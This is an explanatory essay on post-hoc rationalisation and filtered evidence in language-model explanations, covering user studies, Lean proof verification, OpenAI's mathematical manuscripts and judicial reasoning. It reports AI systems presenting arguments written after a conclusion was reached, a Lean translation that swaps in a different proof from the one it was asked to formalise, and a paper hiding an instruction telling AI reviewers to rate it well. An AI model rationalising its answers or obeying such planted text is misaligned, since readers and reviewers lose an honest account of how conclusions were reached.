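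False answers are usually somewhat harder to argue for. Suppose arguments for true answers pass a reader's check 90% of the time and arguments for false answers pass 60% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the answer is true by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which raises the reader's belief from 0.7 to about 0.78. A pass can raise belief only because the argument might have failed, which would have lowered belief to 0.37.

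Now suppose the source can make three independent attempts and show the reader one that passes. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999 for a true answer and 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936 for a false one. The ratio is only 1.07, and belief falls back to about 0.71. The argument on the page may be identical, but it is weaker evidence because the reader was almost certain to see a passing argument whether the answer was true or false.

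A reader who knew how all three attempts had turned out would be much better off:

| Attempts that pass the check | Probability that the answer is true |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.89 |
| Two | 0.57 |
| One | 0.18 |
| None | 0.04 |

A reader who sees only one argument that passes can't tell which of the first three rows applies. The 0.71 is the average over those rows, weighted by how likely each is.

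Real attempts by one model probably aren't independent, because they share the model's mistakes. If they always passed or failed together, three attempts would be no different from one, so the right figure is between 0.71 and 0.78.

Learning that the answer came first doesn't change the 0.70 either, since that figure already reflects however the system gets its answers. It can change if the brother learns where this particular answer came from. If he finds out that the system copied B from another patient's note, for example, he should no longer apply the system's usual 70% accuracy to this case.

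### The clever arguer

Evidence selected because it supports a conclusion is often called filtered evidence. Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Bottom Line*, introduces the problem with two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Boxes with diamonds are more likely to have certain signs, such as a blue stamp, but no sign is conclusive. The owners bid to hire a clever arguer, and the owner of box B wins. The arguer writes at the foot of a page that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with signs that favour box B, leaving out any that favour box A.

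Once the arguer has written that last line, nothing they add above it can change how reliably it indicates where the diamond is. A reader can infer from it only who paid the arguer more. A curious person would list all the signs first and then write an estimate at the bottom, so different signs would have led to a different estimate. *The Bottom Line* applies this to a driver who hears the brakes squeal, doesn't want to pay for a repair, and looks for reasons why the car might be fine. The driver's chance of a crash depends on the rule the driver actually used to reach the conclusion, "Never repair anything expensive", and not on the reasons found afterwards.

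This seems right about the last line, but the rest of the page can still be evidence. If the blue stamp it reports is really there, the stamp is still a sign of a diamond. The story also assumes that the arguer can't change the conclusion once it is written. Schwitzgebel and Ellis note that even highly motivated reasoners may have to give up a favoured conclusion when they can't find a minimally plausible case for it. Having to find such a case is therefore a test of the conclusion, though often an easy one.

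A conclusion reached before its argument was written may still have come from a good method. *Against the Bottom Line*, a reply to Yudkowsky, points out that some method must have picked the conclusion, perhaps physics, the car's manual or a Ouija board, and asks how good that method was. DeepSeek-R1's early answer about "New World Order" probably came from memory, which works well for questions of that sort.

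Yudkowsky comes back to the blue stamp in a second essay, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007). Suppose the arguer never lies but doesn't report everything. Each statement is then real evidence, so an arguer with enough signs to choose from could apparently make a rational listener believe anything. His answer uses a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Somebody tosses it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses were heads. According to Yudkowsky's essay, the probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose what to report. Three possible rules show how far it can vary:

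| The speaker's rule | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Choose three tosses in advance and report them, whatever they are | 0.89 |
| Report three heads, picked at random, if there are at least three | 0.59 |
| Report every head and no tails | 0.06 |

The listener has to consider the speaker's rule for choosing what to report, as well as what the words mean. Under the last rule, a report of three heads means there were also seven unreported tails, so a true statement that seems to favour heads is strong evidence against heads. An argument can count against its own conclusion in the same way. If a system arguing for B would certainly have cited a positive test for B, but cites only vague symptoms, the reader can infer that there probably isn't a positive test.

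Yudkowsky warns against using this as an excuse to dismiss every unwelcome argument. People who already know a subject well, including the best arguments on their own side, have no reason to suppose that a one-sided opponent is hiding something new, but people hearing about it for the first time, from one side only, should be much more careful. That distinction fits the doctor and the brother quite well, but a reader can be familiar with one part of a case and not another. A specialist who knows everything about disease B may still not know what this patient takes, so a one-sided argument could mislead them on that point.

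Courts deal with filtering by hearing two opposed advocates, so that someone has a motive to present each piece of evidence. Yudkowsky thinks that this is almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are only two boxes, but that many real problems have more than two sides. Diagnosis usually involves more than two possibilities. An argument for disease B and another for a drug reaction could both leave out the evidence for disease C.

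### Is rationalisation bad?

Schwitzgebel and Ellis consider how rationalisation affects the people who do it and their audience. They think it does more epistemic harm than good.

A biased search can end in a false belief, or in a true one held too firmly. The bias at each step may be slight, but reasoning about a difficult question involves many judgements of plausibility and relevance, and small biases in the same direction add up. Suppose someone starts out undecided and makes ten judgements that should leave the odds unchanged. If each judgement instead multiplies the odds of the favoured conclusion by 1.2, they end up 86% confident in it.

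Rationalisation also hinders criticism. When people give their real reasons, a critic can challenge either the conclusion or the reasons. Schwitzgebel and Ellis give the example of someone who expects the stock market to rise because a man on television said so. A critic needn't know anything about tomorrow's market to see that this is a bad basis. In the medical case, a doctor who knew that B came from the note could have checked the name on it in a few seconds. Given the argument from symptoms, the doctor thinks about drugs and base rates instead, and if the doctor refutes that argument, the system may just produce another. Rationalisation also hinders self-criticism, because people who rationalise examine reasons that their belief doesn't depend on.

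Finally, rationalisation causes distrust. People see more of it in others than in themselves, and Schwitzgebel and Ellis add that being quick to accuse others of rationalising can be a way of rationalising one's own refusal to listen. Their point is close to Yudkowsky's warning, and it applies to readers who dismiss whatever a language model writes because the reasoning might be post-hoc.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis also consider two reasons to be more relaxed. One is that a community may benefit from passionate advocates who defend unpopular views as well as they can. This works best if the advocates' biases differ, but Schwitzgebel and Ellis suspect that motivated reasoning tends to favour some conclusions over others. The problem may be worse with language models, because people who consult the same model all get arguments with the same bias. In the paired questions that Arcuschin and colleagues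 used, a model's answers could favour Yes or No across a whole category of question.

The origin of an idea doesn't matter if readers can verify every step of the argument for it. Kekulé said the structure of benzene came to him in a dream, which makes no difference as long as he could defend it to other chemists. Schwitzgebel and Ellis doubt that this holds for moral and philosophical arguments, because their quality is hard to judge.

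In an experiment by Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner, participants assessed college applicants and then ranked the importance of school achievement and board scores. Those who had scored high on a measure of aversive racism tended to rank board scores higher when a Black applicant had poor scores and an excellent school record, and to rank school achievement higher when a Black applicant had excellent scores and a poor school record. Either ranking is reasonable enough on its own. But when two standards are available, at least one will often suit the conclusion, and a reader who sees a single assessment can't tell whether the assessor would have used a different standard for another applicant.

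According to a review that Schwitzgebel and Ellis cite, people's bias towards their own side is largely independent of cognitive ability, and cleverer people may just be better at finding arguments. This suggests that greater capability in a language model could affect its readers in two opposite ways. A more capable model is right more often, which raises the 0.70, but if it can also make a false answer look as good as a true one, its arguments add less to that figure.

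Jesse Summers defends rationalisation more directly in *Post Hoc Ergo Propter Hoc* (2017). He argues that sincere rationalisers come under pressure to be consistent with the reasons they have given, which helps them work out which reasons are good. If Dana tells herself that everybody keeps incorrect change, she may have to reconsider when a shopkeeper keeps hers. But in Schwitzgebel and Ellis's sequel, Dana sees Julio keep extra change from a café worker, remembers deciding that it was fine in her own case, and soberly concludes that it is fine for him too, so consistency spreads her original mistake. The benefit Summers describes also requires reasoners to remember having given their reasons. That pressure was absent when Gemini put the same novel's length at 800 pages in one conversation and 600 in another.

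Science has a related problem, which the psychologist Norbert Kerr named HARKing in 1998, for "hypothesising after the results are known". A researcher looks at the results, thinks of a hypothesis that fits them, and writes the paper as if the hypothesis had come first. A rationaliser starts from a conclusion rather than from data, but both conceal how many things they could have tried. If a researcher tests 20 relationships that don't exist, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

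The data in such a paper may be genuine and the hypothesis may be true, but the reader has lost a test that the hypothesis could have failed. The remedy is to test the hypothesis on new data. A doctor can do much the same with a displayed argument. If B would also raise the level of some protein in the blood, and nobody has measured it yet, the doctor can measure it, knowing that the result can't have influenced the argument.

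### Relying on the source's record

If the brother cannot assess the steps at all, he can rely on the system's record. Such records are fundamental in reliabilism, a theory of justification that Alvin Goldman proposed in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). It holds that a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. *The Bottom Line* takes a similar view, since Yudkowsky also judges a conclusion by the method used to choose it.

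If reliabilism is right, the printed argument alone gives the brother little reason to believe its conclusion. He should ask how often the system is right about cases like this one. He can use the argument to improve on that estimate only if he can tell good arguments from bad ones, and by assumption he can't.

Whether the answer is justified depends on whose process we judge. The system copied a diagnosis from a note, which might be a very reliable process in a hospital that rarely misfiles anything. If so, the simplest version of reliabilism implies that the system is justified in answering "B" even here. Goldman avoids this result by also requiring that the believer had no other reliable process available that would have led them to drop the belief if they had used it too. Reading the chart line was such a process, and the system had the chart.

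The brother's own process might be to believe the system whenever its argument sounds right to him. Its reliability depends on how accurate the system is and how well he can tell good arguments from bad ones. In the earlier example, this process would be right 78% of the time for a reader who can check arguments as well as we supposed, and 70% of the time for a reader to whom every argument sounds equally good.

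Reliabilists have a well-known difficulty saying what counts as the same process, and readers face a practical version of it. The system's overall record may be a poor predictor of its accuracy on charts that contain a misfiled note. Its record on those charts is more relevant but covers fewer cases. If the system got 14 out of 20 similar cases right, its true accuracy on such cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%.

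Goldman's theory also doesn't require believers to know that the process is reliable. If the system is in fact very accurate, the brother could be justified in trusting it even if he had no reason to. Even if that view is right, it is little help to someone deciding whether to trust the system, because he needs evidence of its record.

Displayed reasoning could help even a reader who can't follow it. If someone measured how often answers are right when the reasoning has some recognisable feature, such as an expression of doubt, the reader could use that feature to estimate how likely an answer is to be right.

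### Do explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024; see also UC Irvine, 2025) tested people on explanations a language model wrote for answers it had already given. They recorded the model's answer to each question and the probability it assigned to that answer, then prompted it to explain the answer. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with the model's explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

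The measure of success was the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5. The models' own probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, while the readers scored 0.59 to 0.60. The reader in the worked example, who passes 90% of arguments for true answers and 60% of arguments for false ones, would score 0.65 if we count ties as half.

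Everyone in that experiment saw an explanation with each answer, so it doesn't show what the explanations contributed. A second experiment comes closer to showing this, because it varied both how certain the text sounded and how long it was, and the shortest versions, at about nine words, gave no reasons. People were most confident with long explanations, less confident with short ones, and least confident with no reasons. But they scored 0.54 at telling correct answers from incorrect ones with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, so the extra text didn't help them do this.

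Expressions of doubt did help. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's own confidence, people's estimates became more accurate and distinguished better between right and wrong answers. For a reader who knows little about the subject, "I am not sure" may be more useful than a paragraph of reasons, provided the model says it when its answer is likely to be wrong. The models used for the multiple-choice questions, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, are several generations old, and newer models' explanations may be harder or easier to judge.

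Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, did include bare answers. Each of 308 people answered eight factual questions with the help of a fictional model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The researchers had ChatGPT write an explanation to order for the right answer to each question and another for the wrong one. They also added links to sources in half of the cases. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta:

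| What came with the answer | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(People agreed more with the wrong answers in the first row because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.)

Explanations increased people's agreement with both right and wrong answers, though more so with right ones. People also rated how well each response justified its answer on a scale from 1 to 7, and explanations without sources averaged 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. This is very close to the case in which plausible arguments appear equally often for true and false answers, where a plausible argument gives the reader no evidence that the answer is true.

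Sources did better, reducing agreement with wrong answers by ten percentage points when there was no explanation. People clicked on a link in only about 28% of those cases, so either a minority of readers accounted for most of the reduction or the links also helped without being clicked.

In a study by Kim and colleagues, three of ChatGPT's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but its figures were 213 million people out of about 430 million. None of the explanations for right answers had this problem, and people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent. A contradiction can therefore help readers recognize an argument written for a settled conclusion, at least when the argument is short and they can check the arithmetic. But there were only three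 such explanations, and the researchers found the contradictions in ChatGPT's text and did not assign them at random.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of display, including a raw chain of thought. They gave high-school graduates hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers by DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong. There were 25 people in each of five groups, and each person judged eight answers. The last column below is the likelihood ratio for a reader's acceptance, obtained by dividing the first percentage by the second:

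| What readers saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.11 |
| An argument for it, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.28 |
| A summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.29 |
| The chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.39 |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.44 |

Palod and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that chains of thought and arguments written afterwards are persuasive but not informative because they increase acceptance whether or not the answer is right. Arguments written afterwards did increase acceptance of both right and wrong answers, although more for right ones. But the chain of thought raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. Summaries also led people to accept more right answers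 and fewer wrong ones, although the paper claims that only arguments for and against did so.

Each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements, so the seven-point fall in acceptance of wrong answers when readers saw both sides could easily be due to chance. Still, the fall fits what one would expect from Yudkowsky's remarks about courts. A display that argues both sides is less likely to omit the reader's best reason for doubt.

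Readers rated the arguments written afterwards as the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the chain of thought. Yet those arguments were written by a different model that had played no part in reaching the answers. Ratings of the chain of thought were slightly related to correctness. A calculation from the published rates shows that about 55% of the answers were right when a reader found the chain of thought helpful, and about 44% when the reader didn't. But readers who found it helpful accepted 87% of the answers, far more than that difference justifies.

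The filtering problem is mainly about omissions, and *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether readers notice them. Each of 800 people saw a picture, a description of a situation, and a model's moral judgement with its reasoning. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing an important step, inserting a contradiction, or adding an invented detail. Readers reported an error in 69.0% of the texts with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those with an omission. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the intact texts.

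So a reader who finds nothing wrong has fairly good evidence that the text doesn't contradict itself, but much weaker evidence that it is complete. Part of the gap may come from the question, which asked about "a factual or logical error", so someone who noticed a missing step could reasonably answer no. Park and colleagues also acknowledge that some readers may have found the missing steps too obvious to need stating. Confident wording lowered the overall detection rate from 47.0% to 40.5% without changing how much people said they trusted the model.

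Omissions were also the most common fault in reasoning that six models wrote without any tampering, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of the texts according to GPT-5.2, one of the six. Models that checked the altered texts found omissions harder to spot than other errors, just as people did. When asked a general question about errors, they caught 31% of omissions, and when given a prompt that described the different kinds of error, they caught 79%, with false alarms on 20% of the intact texts in both cases. With a prompt aimed only at omissions, they caught 90% but raised false alarms on half of the intact texts.

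If human readers are similar, the brother would gain little from checking the printout again for mistakes. He would probably do better to ask a pharmacist whether anything the patient takes could cause these symptoms.

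## Arguments a reader can check whatever their origin

The patient's brother needs a pharmacist because the printout may leave out something that defeats its argument. Some arguments can't be defeated by anything they leave out, so a reader who can follow them doesn't need to know how the author came to believe the conclusion.

The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach gave this idea its standard form in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). He distinguished the context of discovery, in which someone arrives at a claim, from the context of justification, in which they set out the grounds for it. He illustrated this with the difference between how a thinker finds a theorem and how they present it to the public. He left the study of discovery to psychologists and thought the theory of knowledge should deal only with justification.

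The distinction works best for proofs, since conclusive reasons, as Pollock defines them, have no defeaters. Suppose someone notices that 1 + 3 = 4 and 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and guesses that the first n odd numbers always add up to n². A few cases are a weak reason for a general claim. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it equals 41 × 41. The guess about odd numbers, however, has a proof. The odd number after the first n is 2n + 1, and n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)², so if the claim holds for n, it holds for n + 1. It holds for n = 1, so it holds for every n. The proof supports the theorem as well as it would if nobody had guessed it first.

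The reader may still wrongly judge the proof valid because they misread a line or were tired. So even an argument with no defeaters can leave its reader with an ordinary defeasible reason to believe the conclusion, and the strength of that reason depends on how well the reader can check the proof.

### What a proof checker checks

Machines can do part of the checking. Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs so that a computer can verify them. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* uses the fact that two even numbers have an even sum to explain what a proof is, and in Lean a proof of it could look like this:

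```
theorem even_add (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ m : Nat, a = 2 * m)
    (hb : ∃ n : Nat, b = 2 * n) :
    ∃ k : Nat, a + b = 2 * k := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩
```

The first four lines are the statement that if a is twice some whole number m, and b is twice some whole number n, then a + b is twice some whole number k. `Nat` is the type of the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and `∃` means "there is". The proof comes after the first `by`. It gets m and n from the two assumptions, uses m + n as k, and proves the remaining equation with `omega`, a built-in procedure for simple arithmetic.

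`omega` may try many things before it finds a proof. Lean then translates the proof into very basic steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows by the rules of the logic. If we had offered m × n instead of m + n, Lean would have rejected the file. The kernel has no access to how anyone found the proof, so Reichenbach's distinction is built into its design.

But nothing in Lean checks that the first four lines mean "two even numbers have an even sum". If we had let m, n and k be fractions, 7 would count as even, because it is twice 3.5. The theorem would still be provable and could still be called `even_add`, but it would not be about even numbers. Or if we had added the assumption that a is odd, Lean would also accept a proof that a + b is odd, because no number is both even and odd, and anything follows from contradictory assumptions. A reader should also look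 for the keyword `sorry`, which lets an author leave a gap in a proof, and for any extra axioms.

Here the reader can check the statement in a minute and skip the rest. Research results are harder to check because their statements use definitions that depend on other definitions. Their formal proofs can also be enormous. Epoch AI cites an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines of Lean to formalise, mainly because the Lean version had to derive a deep earlier result that the paper could cite. Readers can be confident in the theorem without reading those lines, as long as someone has read the definitions behind its statement.

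Mistakes in formalising statements and definitions are common enough to matter. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Meta claimed in May 2026 to have formalised 26 textbooks, but that the result contained many errors. If the files compiled without gaps or extra axioms, the errors must have been in what the statements and definitions meant. By September AI systems had become much better at this, and experts accepted Anthropic's formalisation, roughly 13 million lines long, of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

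### A correct theorem with a different proof

Suppose the formal statement does match the informal claim. A Lean proof then shows that the claim is true, but it doesn't show that the argument in the accompanying paper is any good. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the polynomial

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

and the claim that p(x) is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a written proof that factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and declared both factors nonnegative. Both steps are wrong. When x = 0, that product is −1, while p(0) is 1. They asked for the same argument in Lean, and the model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). So the theorem is true and Lean confirms it, but the written argument is still worthless.

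Bastounis and colleagues explain that this happens because the model revises its Lean code until it compiles, and the test is whether the code proves the theorem, not whether it follows the written proof. If the written proof is wrong, the model can pass only by finding a different one.

They found milder mismatches in a famous case. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. It claimed that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time, and published a paper and Lean code. One lemma in the paper bounds the size of a function after undoing a derivative N. If ‖F‖ₘ measures the size of F and its derivatives up to order m, the two versions are:

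- paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

The Lean version needs control of one more derivative, so it is weaker and can neither confirm the paper's lemma nor count as evidence against it. The paper's argument for the lemma is that the terms of a certain series shrink like (1 + |k|)⁻³, which is fast enough for the sum over a two-dimensional grid to converge. A reader who knows Fourier series can check this without Lean. Elsewhere, Bastounis and colleagues found that the Lean code proves a different bound by a substantially different method.

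They do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs. On an inference graph, the two proofs would be two nodes for one conclusion. The Lean argument could be undefeated even if the written one were defeated, and a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on it. Mathematicians who want to reuse the paper's lemmas and methods still have to check the paper.

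Bastounis and colleagues say that this kind of translation "may offer no confidence" in the written argument, which seems too strong as a general rule. If the Lean proof follows the paper closely in most places, it supports those parts of the paper, and readers can check this by comparing the two. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Like the impossibility of listing everything an ideal reasoner would conclude, this rules out a general method, but readers can still compare two versions of one lemma.

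### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* quotes part of the prompt, which told the model that even if a problem was open, "the intention is that you should resolve it and present a full solution". This is close to giving a clever arguer the conclusion in advance, although the model could often choose whether to prove or disprove a claim.

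That pressure doesn't affect whether the formalised theorems are true, provided that the formal statements are right. For the other results, a reader has to rely on the written proofs and on what is known about the model. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures as 300 formalised top-line results against 719 manuscripts, or about 42%, while Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third. A formalised top-line result means that the manuscript's main theorem has a Lean proof, but its other claims may not.

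OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the release. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a sign error invalidated the central argument of one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, in some cases to repair proofs. thezvi notes that the three withdrawn manuscripts were among those without Lean proofs. This is weak statistical evidence for formalisation. If 42% of the manuscripts had Lean proofs and errors were spread at random, three bad manuscripts would all lack Lean proofs about one time in five, and these three shared a single error. The better reason to trust the formalised results is that a Lean proof won't compile if a necessary step has a wrong sign.

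It is unclear who caught the error. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), from late November, credits outside experts, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it.

Independent checking since then has mostly been piecemeal. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries most about the unformalised proofs. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed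 them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. A valid proof that no expert can follow is of little use to readers until somebody rewrites or formalises it.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. An invented example shows why the number of failures matters for the unformalised results. Suppose the model solves 300 problems, and a selection process publishes 95% of its correct proofs and 2% of its incorrect ones. If the model tried 1,000 problems, 285 correct proofs and 14 incorrect ones would be published, so about 95% would be correct. If it tried 4,000, there would be 74 incorrect ones, and only about 79% would be correct. A reader who had fully checked a proof would not need the number of failures to judge it.

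OpenAI treated an earlier release differently. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026), it said it had helped formalise the proofs in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness. In October it warned that unformalised results could contain problems. A week before that warning, an independent advisory group of mathematicians had recommended that companies release formalised proofs whenever possible, according to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026). OpenAI consulted the group about the release, but the group did not endorse the proofs.

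Later in October OpenAI announced a result about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, but showed the argument only to a small circle. Hindustan Times reports that the proof is 1,147 pages long and that a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced it is correct before releasing it. Until then, outsiders are in the brother's position and can judge the claim only by the record of the model and the company, even if they are the world's leading experts on the subject.

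### Grading the whole proof

For a long time, math benchmarks graded only final answers because a computer can easily compare two numbers. On such a benchmark, a model can receive credit for a right answer it reached through an illogical shortcut, as Claude did on some Putnam problems.

In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), an early test of whole proofs, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of their release. Human experts graded the solutions much as they would a contestant's. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a quarter of the points and every other model less than 5%, although models of that generation did well on competitions that ask only for a number. The graders saw models assume that a pattern from small cases held in general, the same mistake as concluding that n² + n + 41 is always prime because it is prime for small n.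 In the *Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of more than 5,000 human-graded proofs, the same researchers found that the gap between performance on final answers and on proofs varied a good deal between models.

Those scores are long out of date. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that unreleased models had solved five of the six problems at the International Math Olympiad. Today Headline's *Mathematicians Question AI Performance at International Math Olympiad* contrasts this with a parallel test in which none of five publicly available models produced a completely correct solution. It also objects that models often write several solutions and submit the one they judge best, an option contestants don't have. This is a reasonable objection to comparing the models with students, but the number of failed drafts doesn't affect whether the submitted proof is valid.

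As problems get harder, fewer people can grade the proofs. First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems, requires complete arguments in specialised fields. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI concedes that it is hard to establish whether such arguments are correct without expert review. Language models can read far more proofs than experts can, but the models that Petrov and colleagues tried as graders in *Proof or Bluff?* gave scores that were much too high, awarding points for unjustified steps. Newer models presumably grade better.

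Hidden text might also change the verdict of a language model that reads prose, even though it gives no reason to think a paper is sound. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a biomechanics paper in which a figure contained an instruction to any AI reviewer to give the paper a good review, in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph. Such an instruction has no effect on Lean's kernel, which checks only whether the steps follow.

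### When a proof is too long to read

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. Their proof reduces the problem to well over a thousand configurations, too many for anyone to check by hand, so they used a computer. Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that this was a new kind of mathematics. Mathematicians could survey traditional proofs, meaning they could go through the whole argument and see that it worked. Nobody had surveyed this one, so belief in the theorem rested partly on a well-run computer experiment.

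Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that surveyability matters for finding out whether we have a proof, but isn't part of what makes something a proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued in the same year that the dependence on experience was not new. A mathematician who does a long multiplication on paper also relies on pen, paper and a fallible memory.

Both replies seem right, and they leave Tymoczko with a good point about readers. Even if the theorem follows deductively from the axioms, a reader's reason to believe it includes the claim that the computer worked. The same goes for long proofs without computers. Suppose that each step of a draft has a 1% chance of being wrong, and that a careful reader notices 95% of wrong steps and never objects to a correct one. If the reader finds no errors in a ten-step proof, the chance that it has none is 99.5%. For a 500-step proof,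 it is only about 78%:

P(every step is right | no error found) = (0.99 / (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.05))⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78

A second, equally careful reader whose mistakes were independent of the first reader's would raise this to nearly 99%. Real readers tend to miss the same things, such as a step everyone in the field takes for granted, so the gain is probably smaller.

Mathematicians have run into this problem repeatedly. Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of argument with large computer calculations. The Indian Express recounts that after years of review the referees couldn't certify the whole proof, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it. More recently, the company Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills tens of thousands of pages. Quanta Magazine reports that Axiom found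 96 errors in 47 published papers, all of them minor and correctable. Referees had presumably missed every one, but the theorem still held, which suggests that a result is often true even when its published proof contains an error.

Machine checking changes which program a reader has to trust, though the dependence on a computer that bothered Tymoczko remains. Appel and Haken wrote their program for the four color theorem alone, whereas Georges Gonthier finished a proof of it in 2005 with Coq, a general proof assistant whose core other people use and test on unrelated work. The reader could still turn out to be wrong, but a bug that affected only this theorem would be much less likely.

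### A judge's hunch

Proof checkers can verify few arguments outside mathematics. Judicial opinions are a useful comparison because judges often know the result they want before they write, and institutions exist to check what they have written.

Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge in Texas, described how he decided difficult cases in *The Judgment Intuitive* (1929). He went through all the material, brooded over it, and waited for a hunch about the right result. Only then did he work out a legal justification, partly to satisfy himself and partly to satisfy his critics. Sceptics about legal reasoning took such accounts to show that a judge's written opinion is mere decoration.

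Richard Wasserstrom answered them in *The Judicial Decision* (1961) with a version of Reichenbach's distinction. How a judge arrives at a result is a separate question from whether the law supports it. The opinion addresses the second question, so it can justify the ruling even if the result came from a hunch. A judge can also treat the hunch as a proposal and abandon it if they can't find an adequate justification. Judges do sometimes change their minds after finding that an opinion "won't write".

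Wasserstrom is right that a hunch doesn't by itself discredit an opinion. But legal arguments are defeasible, so his defence works only if somebody looks for what the judge left out. Suppose a judge rules that a tenant owes an extra month's rent because the lease requires written notice and the tenant gave it by phone. A statute the opinion doesn't mention makes spoken notice sufficient if the landlord acknowledged it. If this landlord did, the statute undercuts the inference from the lease. The tenant's lawyer has a strong incentive to find the statute and can raise it on appeal. The landlord's lawyer may answer that it covers only leases signed after it took effect, which would defeat the tenant's objection and reinstate the ruling. The appeal court then has a much fuller inference graph than the first opinion contained, and it never had to ask what prompted the judge's hunch.

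This depends on the loser having a competent lawyer and enough money to appeal. Many litigants have neither. When a judge approves a search warrant for the police, nobody argues the other side. Lawyers can use only what they know about, so evidence a prosecutor conceals may never reach the court. Both sides may also overlook the same statute, and appeal judges often decide only the points the parties raise.

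Appeals are weakest on questions of fact and discretion. If a trial judge writes that a witness seemed evasive, the appeal court has only a transcript and will usually defer to the judge, who saw the witness. It will usually defer on sentencing too, because several sentences may be defensible for the same crime. Only a comparison across many cases would reveal that a judge is harsher towards one group, as with the assessors of college applicants.

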